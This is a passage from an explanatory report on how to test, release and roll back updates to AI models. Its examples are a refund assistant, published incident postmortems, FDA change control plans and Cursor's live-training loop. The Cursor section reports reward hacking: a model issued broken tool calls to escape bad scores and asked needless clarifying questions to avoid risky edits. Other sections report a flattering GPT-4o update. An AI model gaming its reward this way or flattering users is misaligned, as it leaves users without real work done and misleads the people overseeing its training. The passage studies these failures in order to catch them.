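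That last rule might have shortened the September incident, depending on the time limit and whether anyone had already acknowledged the alert.

The guidelines also call for agent records that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. AI models can develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable, so evidence about one model may be of little use in judging the next.

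By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The company also now trains frontier models without live internet access.

OpenAI restarted its training on 1 October with extra safeguards, but on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. One reason to invite outside reviewers is that a company's own reviewers may share the builders' assumptions.

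OpenAI's leaders have proposed that every AI company prove its safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how this requirement would be enforced.

The refund shop doesn't need a safety case on this scale, but it should train candidates against a copy of the order system. A candidate that learns by trial and error with the real refund tool could pay out money before it reaches the release gate.

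### From shadow run to full release

Once the manager has approved a candidate for live exposure, the shop can release it in four stages:

| Stage | Who gets the candidate's answers | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | Crashes, slow replies, high costs, and different first decisions on real requests | How customers respond |
| Canary release | A small share of customers | Large faults that appear only in live use | Small increases in rare errors |
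| A/B test | A random group, compared with a similar group on the old version | Changes in errors, complaints and later outcomes | Harm that nobody measures, or that appears after the test |
| Full release | Everyone | Very rare faults, and problems under full load | The cause, because there's no longer a group on the old version |

In a shadow run, the candidate can't use tools that change anything. If both versions could pay refunds, some customers would get two. The shop provides a simulated refund tool and compares the candidate's attempted actions with the live version's actions. The shop can run the candidate on all 33,000 daily conversations this way, but only the decisions before the two versions diverge are directly comparable.

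OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, simulating more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model produced about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Employees' coding tasks may not resemble everything that outside customers ask for.

A canary release and an A/B test can both send a small share of traffic to the candidate. A canary release limits the damage while the team watches for an obvious fault, whereas an A/B test estimates the size of a difference between versions, so it needs a random comparison group and a sample size chosen in advance. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who writes three times about one parcel always gets the same one.

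#### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose the shop wants to notice if serious errors rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 conversations. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002, so n is about 23,500. If each group gets 5% of the assistant's traffic, or about 1,670 conversations a day, the test takes 14 days. It would still miss one in five real increases of this size.

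Larger increases show up much sooner:

| Serious errors per 1,000 rise from 1 to | Conversations in each group | Days with 5% of traffic in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78,400 | 47 |
| 2 | 23,500 | 14 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 5 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,100 | Less than 1 |

The last two rows are rough because the formula works poorly when a group has only a few errors. Even so, the table shows that a one-day or two-day canary release with 5% of traffic can catch a fivefold or tenfold rise but will usually miss a doubling.

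Reviewers also have to find the errors, which means reading about 1,200 refund conversations per group if the serious errors are undue refunds and 5% of conversations end in a refund. They should then divide the errors by all the conversations in the group, because the error rate per refund stays the same if a candidate pays twice as many refunds and the same share are undue, even though customers get twice as many undue refunds.

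If the candidate doubles the error rate, a 14-day test with 5% of traffic causes about 23 extra errors, compared with about 470 if everyone had been using it. If the candidate would instead have halved the error rate, the customers who waited 14 days for it experience about 220 errors that it would have prevented. The shop could shorten the test by giving each version half of the traffic after a successful canary release. Each group would then reach 23,500 conversations in a day and a half, though that leaves little time for complaints to arrive.

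### Answers can get worse without a new model

A team that stages only its model updates can still release a fault through the software and hardware that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

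The second fault, a wrong setting on one type of chip, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from new code for choosing the next word. That code triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug could remove the most likely next word from the model's options.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers check the system by hand, and released changes to small canary groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users started complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation until late in the month. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

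A fault like the first one is hard to detect with an A/B test. Suppose a similar fault affected 0.8% of the refund assistant's conversations and caused a serious error in a tenth of those. The error rate would rise from 1 to 1.8 per 1,000, and by the sample-size formula, a test with 5% of traffic in each group would need about three weeks to detect the increase. Comparing servers would reveal the fault much sooner, because all the extra errors would come from a few of them. The log should therefore record which server and hardware handled each conversation.

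Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The shop can do this by sending the live assistant the same few hundred test complaints every day. The shop would also notice if its model supplier had changed something.

Faults of another kind affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026, again without any change to a model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the surrounding product:

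| Change | Reason for it | What went wrong | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Users had complained about long waits | Users found the answers less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | Lower costs when users resumed work | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 26 March to 10 April |
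| An instruction to write less | A new model wrote too much | The quality of its code fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change in response to feedback and reversed it after later feedback. Users who complained about waiting were right about the delay, but they couldn't tell Anthropic how much intelligence other users would give up to avoid it.

The third change was a short instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests and removed lines from the prompt one by one. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. It now plans to test every change to this prompt broadly, and to use gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods for any change that might make Claude less capable.

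Anthropic also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public build of Claude Code. Two unrelated experiments had made the deletion bug hard to reproduce at first. One was a message queuing experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing external builds.

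### When to roll back

The team should choose its rollback triggers before the release, while nobody has a reason to defend the new version. For some errors, one case is enough to trigger a rollback. For example, if the refund assistant shows one customer another customer's address, the shop should stop the release at once.

More common errors need a count. With 5% of traffic and a normal rate of 1 serious error per 1,000 conversations, the canary group should have about 1.7 a day. Suppose the shop rolls back if it finds seven or more in one day, and that the errors are independent:

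| True serious errors per 1,000 | Chance of a rollback on any one day | Chance within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.2% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 54% |
| 5 | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

This trigger stops a tenfold rise almost immediately and rarely stops a harmless version. It misses a doubling almost half the time, so the shop still needs the full A/B comparison at the end of the 14 days. It also works only if somebody finds the errors on the day they happen, since a three-day delay in reading the refund conversations delays the trigger by three days.

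A rollback trigger shouldn't depend on ratings alone, because customers like some of the errors. It should also compare the canary group with customers on the old version over the same days. If a delivery strike causes more errors in both groups, going back to the old version won't help.

#### Emergency fixes

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on Sunday night, before the full rollback. An emergency fix like this can reduce harm quickly, but it's another change to the live system, and one line in a prompt can cause a new fault, as Anthropic found with the instruction to write less.

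At the refund shop, the engineer on duty needs no approval to return to the last approved version, switch off the refund tool, or send refund cases to staff. Each of these steps either uses something the shop has already tested or limits what the assistant can do. A fix that adds a sentence to the prompt needs a second person's approval and a quick run through the open set of known problems. It then goes through the full tests, and if it hasn't passed within two days, the shop withdraws it and sends the affected cases to staff.

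Temporary fixes also need a record of what they were for. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word under one setting, and it added a workaround. Nobody knew that the workaround was also hiding the compiler bug. In August 2025, engineers believed they had fixed the original cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug to users. With a record, the team would know to treat the removal of an old fix as a new change, with its own tests and canary release, although the record might not have revealed the bug.

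### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback is only quick if the old version still works. Its tools may have changed since, or the new version may have stored customer notes in a format the old one can't read. The shop should keep the previous version running on a little test traffic and practise switching back. It also has to restore the model, prompt, tools and settings together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt.

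The old version may have problems too. If the new release closed a security hole, a rollback reopens it. In that case, it may be safer to switch off the affected tool until the team repairs the new version.

Even a perfect rollback changes only the answers that people get from then on. Suppose a faulty refund assistant serves everyone for five days and makes 1 extra serious error per 1,000 conversations, or about 167 errors in total. If some of those are wrongly refused refunds, the shop still has to find the affected customers in the logs, using the version number on each conversation, and pay them. Similarly, restoring the old GPT-4o didn't let OpenAI undo the encouragement to act on impulse that the flattering version had already given someone.

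Stored memories also survive a rollback. If the faulty assistant noted that a customer "prefers a refund without a delivery check", the old version will read this note and may follow it. The shop should set aside every note the faulty version wrote until somebody has reviewed it. OpenAI saw some cases in which a user's stored memories made flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

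The faulty version also leaves records that could enter the next round of training. Five days of conversations make up about a sixth of the refund assistant's monthly feedback. If customers liked the undue refunds, training on their high ratings could reproduce the mistake in the next candidate after the shop thinks it has fixed the problem. The team should keep these records out of the training set until reviewers have checked them, but it shouldn't delete them, because it needs them to find the cause and write new test cases.

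The same problem arises if a company uses one model to generate training examples for another or to grade its answers. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that a company be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, so it can remove the effects of the bad output. If a faulty model had helped label complaints, the shop would need to find every label marked with that model's version number, have another reviewer redo those labels, and retest any candidate trained on the original labels.

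Reversing a release may not bring customers back either. Anthropic had reversed all three Claude Code changes by 20 April 2026 and reset usage limits for every subscriber on 23 April. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks.

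## Getting permission for future changes in advance

The refund shop's manager can approve a new version without asking anyone outside the company. A manufacturer of medical software in the US often can't, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a particular version of a device. If the manufacturer retrains the model, the evidence the FDA examined no longer applies to the version that patients get. But if the FDA reviewed every retraining from scratch, hospitals would have to keep using the older model during each review, even when the new one was better.

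The FDA uses predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to avoid both problems. A manufacturer applying for authorisation describes some future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application. In the separated loop, the manufacturer operates a gate that the FDA has approved in advance.

The FDA proposed such plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law covers every type of device, as the FDA explained in a January 2025 webinar.

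### The three parts of a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts.

#### Description of modifications

The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They may include:

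- better measured performance after retraining on more data of the same kind
- new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age
- use for a particular group of the device's existing patients, once there is enough data on them

The description should also cover how often the manufacturer expects to update the device and whether software or people will carry out the updates. If the device may adapt to each hospital's patients, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions would justify a different version.

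#### Modification protocol

The protocol describes how the manufacturer will build, test and release each change. Its four parts are data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new cases and keep the test data away from its developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, a stricter separation than the refund shop's split by customer. The FDA also asks what would stop somebody from adding or deleting records to influence the model, and how the manufacturer will prevent bias if it reuses a test set. The FDA lets the manufacturer choose the methods.

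The retraining part identifies which pieces of the software may change and what can trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a shift in the data, or a date.

The manufacturer chooses its performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks beforehand. It should compare the changed device with both the original and the last modified version, which helps prevent bio-creep. It should also check that a gain on one measure hasn't caused an unacceptable loss on another. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a broken test computer.

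Update procedures cover installation, new instructions for users, and monitoring. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update, how the manufacturer will detect worse results for one group of patients, and whether it has criteria for rolling back the update. It also asks whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences. Similarly, the refund shop could rerun previously refused requests through the new model after an update and contact customers who should have been paid.

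#### Impact assessment

Here the manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect, which can differ from their separate effects, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

The FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to its methods in all four parts of the protocol. A reviewer can then quickly see if a change has no test.

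### A worked example from intensive care

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms.

Its plan has two conditions. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of the figures, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer runs both versions on 2,000 new episodes:

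- The original detects 1,800, or 90%.
- The retrained version detects 1,790, or 89.5%.
- The retrained version misses 50 that the original caught, and catches 40 that the original missed.

If b is the number of newly missed episodes, c the number newly caught, and n the total, the standard error of the change is:

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √[90 − 100/2,000] / 2,000 ≈ 0.47 points

The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity therefore runs from about −1.4 to +0.4 points. All of it lies above −2, so the retrained version passes if false alarms have also fallen significantly. With 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −3.4 to +2.4, and the version would fail even though the estimated loss is the same.

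If an update passes its tests, the manufacturer revises the instructions, tells users and documents the change, but doesn't need to submit a new application. Because this plan measures the margin from the original device, later updates can't lower sensitivity below 88% if the tests are right.

In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but it can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this ability to the device's official uses. Its plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to submit a new application. A plan can therefore delay a real improvement that nobody foresaw.

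### Automatic updates

A plan can cover a device that updates itself, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency considers this more complex than manual updating. It suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change and recommends that they discuss the idea with the agency before applying.

The FDA recommends setting pass criteria for every planned change, including automatic ones. Under an authorised plan, software could check a new version against these criteria without a person, but the device would have to keep its old version if the new one failed. This is much closer to the automatic gates in *Regimes* than to a direct loop.

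### What a plan can't cover

By law, every change in a plan has to stay within the device's intended use, so the intensive-care software couldn't become a tool for choosing drugs. The FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is meant for, would be too hard to judge in advance.

There are exceptions. In October 2025, RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quoted FDA official Paulsen as saying the agency had authorised at least a handful of plans with changes such as adding a compatible device or a human genetic variant.

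Small changes don't belong in a plan either, because they don't require a new application. The manufacturer documents them in its own quality system. It usually has to apply again to change the plan itself.

A change needs no new application only if the manufacturer implements it exactly as authorised, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August 2025 edition. A manufacturer that skips a planned test and releases the update anyway has probably lost its advance permission. According to the 2024 text, a deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can ask for its seizure or a court order.

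### Few manufacturers have used them

Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan. The FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023.

The plans also differed in how much they reported:

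| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Way of notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The researchers used FDA databases, so some of the missing elements may exist but not be public. That would still be a problem for a hospital that wants to know how its software may change.

In November 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. The 2026 figures don't separate automatic updates from manual ones, so they can't show whether this has changed.

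### Generative AI doesn't fit easily

A PCCP works best when the manufacturer can predict the change and measure the result. Both are harder with generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* summarises a discussion paper the FDA published on 18 August 2026. The paper describes devices that can change through their model, prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow or user interface. Most of these parts are also in the refund assistant's inventory, and a plan that covered only retraining would miss most of them.

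The FDA is considering whether to evaluate such devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate and credential doctors. It is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could get useful devices to patients sooner, but some patients would be exposed to faults that a longer review might have caught. Monitoring might also miss those faults, and the paper acknowledges that some users may not recognise a wrong answer.

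None of this is a rule yet. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance and consists of 26 discussion questions. One group of questions concerns files that the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA. These files might help a device manufacturer that rents its model and can't describe how the supplier trained it. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

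### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Once the duties for these systems apply, a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

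Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification.

The same article covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A change to such a system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A bank's credit model could therefore adjust its weights within the documented limits, but the provider would need a new assessment if it turned the model into a tool for screening job applicants.

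This resembles a PCCP but differs in who gives permission. A US device manufacturer needs the FDA to authorise its plan. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the provider of a hiring tool can often approve its own list of future changes.

Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that continues to learn must eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the people recruiters hire may repeat the bias in its own earlier rankings.

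The Act does not specify how to meet this requirement. Using a separate candidate model and a release gate would be one way, but Article 15(4) mentions neither. A direct loop isn't automatically illegal, but its provider would have to explain how the system still meets the Act's requirements after each update.

Other countries may adopt rules more like the FDA's. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that in August 2026 an international forum of medical-device regulators finalised principles for regulators to consider when they write their own rules on predetermined change control plans.

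### What is binding, and what chat products may do

| Source | Is it binding? | What it means for a model change |
|---|---|---|
| Section 515C of US device law | Yes | A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application |
| FDA guidance on plans | No | Manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law |
| A manufacturer's authorised plan | Yes, for changes made under it | A significant change that departs from it probably needs a new application |
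| FDA discussion paper of August 2026 | No | The FDA wants comments and sets no requirements |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, once these duties apply | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |
| International principles on plans | No | National regulators decide whether to adopt them |

None of these rules requires the refund shop to get permission for an update, because its assistant isn't a medical device and giving refunds in a shop isn't on the EU's high-risk list. Under these rules, the shop could retrain the assistant on its star ratings every night. Other laws, such as those on privacy and consumer rights, still apply, but they mostly cover how the assistant treats customers and their data, not whether the shop checks an update before releasing it.

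The same company may have some products that are medical devices and others that are not. In the US, software becomes a medical device through its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without being a device, while a similar model sold for diagnosing heart attacks would need authorisation. Software for health professionals can also fall outside the definition. The FDA considers, among other things, how far the professional can evaluate the output independently.

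The strictest rules currently cover few of the systems that change fastest. MedTech Dive reported after the August discussion paper that consumer tools were spreading while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Two generative tools that draft reports on chest X-rays received the FDA's Breakthrough designation in 2026, which gives them help with development and review but doesn't authorise their sale.

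A chat company could still write its own plan. The refund shop might commit to retraining its assistant every month on reviewed complaints about missing parcels. Updates could change only how the assistant handles those complaints, and could not alter the refund limit. The shop could use the leakage test described earlier to check whether other decisions had changed. But it would have to enforce the plan on itself, and could abandon the plan whenever following it delayed a popular feature.

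### Is approval in advance too slow?

The low number of plans suggests that many manufacturers don't find them worthwhile. A plan takes work before the first sale, when the manufacturer may not know which changes it will want. JD Supra published advice that companies should weigh a plan against launching without one and applying for changes later.

Whether a plan saves time depends on how often the manufacturer uses it. Suppose a plan adds two months to the first review, and each change would otherwise need a separate three-month application. The manufacturer is a month ahead after one planned change and 13 months ahead after five, but it loses two months if it never makes any. The law firm King & Spalding argues that a plan could save years over a device's life.

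If the manufacturer and the FDA can't resolve a problem with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

The objection is stronger for products like Meituan's complaints agent, whose team repairs mistakes as they appear and can't list next month's mistakes in advance. A plan could instead authorise a method, such as training on verified repairs and then testing for regressions. This should work for more examples of a familiar task, but it would not cover a new tool or a new kind of request, and customers often ask for those.

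The FDA could also reduce the number of devices that need such permission. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from its device centre, includes a September notice on exempting some radiology software from premarket notification, the most common route to market. Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* found that plans in 2024 were concentrated in two fields, one of which was radiology. Manufacturers of exempt software would have much less reason to write a plan.

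### Is it too loose?

Other critics could object that the FDA approves the test without seeing the result. The manufacturer collects the new data, runs the comparison and decides whether the device has passed. If the manufacturer later applies for another change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan, but doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate.

The manufacturer must still keep the evidence for each update, and it can't lower a pass mark without permission. The FDA also expects it to monitor the device's safety and performance as the device changes. The plan also affects competitors, who often bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, they must compare their device with the version from before the planned changes. Once the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later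 application, they can use that version for the comparison.

These rules protect patients only if the plan contains the right tests. If a medical device's plan lacked an important test, as OpenAI lacked one for flattery, the same fault could get through in several updates before the FDA looked at the device again. Monitoring might catch the fault earlier, but there is little public evidence on how often this happens. Dabek and colleagues counted plans and examined their contents, so we can't tell from their study whether the devices became safer or less safe as manufacturers updated them under the plans.

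## How fast the loop can run

Every check before release, such as the FDA's review of a changed medical device, keeps people on the old version while they wait, and a slow check can do more harm than it prevents.

### The case for speed

Conditions change after a release. If a delivery firm's workers strike on Monday, customers will ask about it by Tuesday, and an assistant that can't learn until next month may mishandle their questions for weeks. Dong and colleagues argue that a model's quality is limited by the data and simulations its developers prepared before release unless it also learns from the much wider range of situations it encounters in use.

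Known faults also persist while a fix waits. Suppose the refund assistant makes k errors a day because of a fault the team already understands, and the gate delays the fix by T days. The fix has a probability p of being faulty itself, in which case it would cause b errors a day for the s days it takes the shop to notice. If the gate catches every faulty fix, waiting is worthwhile only when:

p × b × s > k × T

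At 33 undue refunds a day, a week's delay allows 231 of them. If 5% of fixes are faulty and the shop needs a week to notice, the delay is worthwhile only if a faulty fix would cause more than 660 errors a day, or 2% of all conversations. With a six-hour gate, that threshold drops to 24 errors a day. These numbers are a good argument against long delays for ordinary errors, but not against a quick test. The argument doesn't hold when one error, such as showing a stranger a customer's address, does as much damage as hundreds of undue refunds.

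A third argument is that simulated users differ from real ones. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by the code-editor company Cursor in March 2026). Even the computer is hard to simulate. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

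Finally, training tends to work better on data produced by the version being trained, which researchers call on-policy data. Records from an older version include mistakes the model no longer makes and none of its new ones. Jackson and colleagues add that such records make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week, each trained on fresh data. With weekly releases, a team can make one such update, or many using increasingly outdated data.

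Dong and colleagues' method partly avoids this choice. It saves the beginnings of real interactions and has the model write a new next reply during training. The model can then learn from its own current replies for 20 or 100 training steps before anyone uses the new version. The saved beginnings still come from an older version of the model, and the researchers tested the method only on text games.

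### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live feedback for Tab, its autocomplete tool. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor released new versions throughout the day, using the suggestions that people accepted or rejected as training data. It then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals.
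2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release several versions a day. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first measure is also close to the training signal, since part of the reward came from the model's edits. The shorter delays are harder to explain as a side effect of training on the measure.

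This is a separated loop, because a version that fails step 3 doesn't reach users. But Cursor hasn't disclosed who or what approves a release, which losses count as significant, whether the suites include safety tests, or how it would return users to an earlier version. It may have good procedures for all of this. At 34 releases a week, though, even a loss of 0.05 points per release would add up to 1.7 points in a week.

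Some fast loops use an updated model to collect feedback before it has passed the gate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is an open-source recipe for training a code-completion model on accepted and rejected suggestions. It sends the updated model back to the coding agent to collect more feedback, and only afterwards runs an A/B test to decide on full deployment. Some users therefore get versions that haven't passed any test. The A/B test also measures the acceptance rate, which the training was meant to raise.

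Few companies could copy Cursor's timetable. Jackson and colleagues say that live feedback is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. In five hours, the refund assistant has about 6,900 conversations and receives about 45 ratings. At 2,000 tokens each, the conversations total about 14 million tokens, less than 1% of what Cursor uses in a cycle.

Cursor may no longer use the five-hour cycle. By November 2026, the models menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but not Composer.

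### Which faults users expose

Cursor found two cases of reward hacking in this loop. In the first, Composer learned to issue broken tool calls. The training pipeline discarded any example with an invalid call, so a broken call on a difficult task let the model avoid a bad score.

Suppose that success earned 1 point and failure cost 1 point. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn −0.6 points on average:

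0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A broken call would earn 0, which is more than a real attempt would earn on average for any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never pushed the model back towards editing. The share of replies with edits would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

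Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, but real users want their work done, so each attempted hack reveals a flaw in the training system.

Their two examples give this only limited support. Cursor caught the second hack by tracking how often the model made edits, but hasn't said how it found the first. Users' annoyance couldn't have corrected the model in the first case, because the pipeline threw those examples away.

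The claim is most convincing for faults that users notice and object to, such as an edit that breaks their program. An edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in the code for months and would count as a success under Cursor's first measure. Users may also notice a fault and like it, such as a refund they weren't owed. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. Even then, what users want may harm the shop or another customer.

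Developers can also find reward hacking without relying on users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that a later model became more prone to it after training on artificial tasks, and that Cursor used AI monitoring agents to find the problems. But Cursor says that existing benchmarks don't measure communication style well. Live feedback is therefore most useful for faults like an irritating tone, which people notice immediately.

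### Learning quickly without replacing the released model

A team can also adapt a system quickly by leaving the released model alone and changing something smaller and easier to undo.

#### Memory built from feedback

With the memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested in July 2026, an agent can use a lesson on its next attempt. On their banking tasks, corrections after failures raised Mistral Large's success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 24.8% to 39.7%. Lessons also worked across models, since Sonnet reached 31.4% using only rules that the weaker Mistral had written.

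The agents sometimes failed at tasks they had already completed. When Mistral learned from corrections, it repeated only 65% of its successes on the next attempt, compared with 88% when it learned only from whether it had succeeded. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the simulated customers varied and each condition ran only once. The researchers also suspect that a rule general enough to help another model can cause errors in cases that only look similar.

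No person reviewed the lessons. The lack of review matters more in a real service, where feedback can be wrong and where, as the experiments on accumulated memory showed, stored experience can make an agent less safe.

#### A guardrail that updates every day

LiSA, a guardrail by Kim and colleagues (May 2026), keeps its model fixed and rebuilds its written rules at the end of each simulated day. On three benchmarks, its average F1 score, which penalizes both wrong refusals and wrong approvals, rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When 20% of the reports were wrong, the score still reached 0.917, compared with 0.854 without the requirement that new lessons have enough evidence.

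By default, a general rule needs a confidence of 0.55 before the guardrail uses it. Four reports with no contradictions give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so five is the minimum. One contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting reports.

This protection has two gaps. When the system writes a new general rule, every report from that day that called for the same decision counts as support, whatever the report was about. Five unrelated complaints about wrong refusals could therefore be enough to activate a rule about one of them. The system also writes narrower rules where similar cases have different correct answers, and these need no minimum confidence, so two conflicting reports can be enough to create one. The researchers tested the guardrail on separate cases after each update, but only to measure progress, so a poor score wouldn't have stopped the update. A real service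 would need to block updates that fail this test.

#### Updates that preserve the released file

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the weights in use while keeping the released file recoverable. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, so many possible values round to the same one. Suppose the stored value is 0.50 and everything from 0.45 to 0.55 rounds to it. An update can move the weight to 0.53, and rounding still gives 0.50. The update is a separate file, and the operator can undo it by subtraction.

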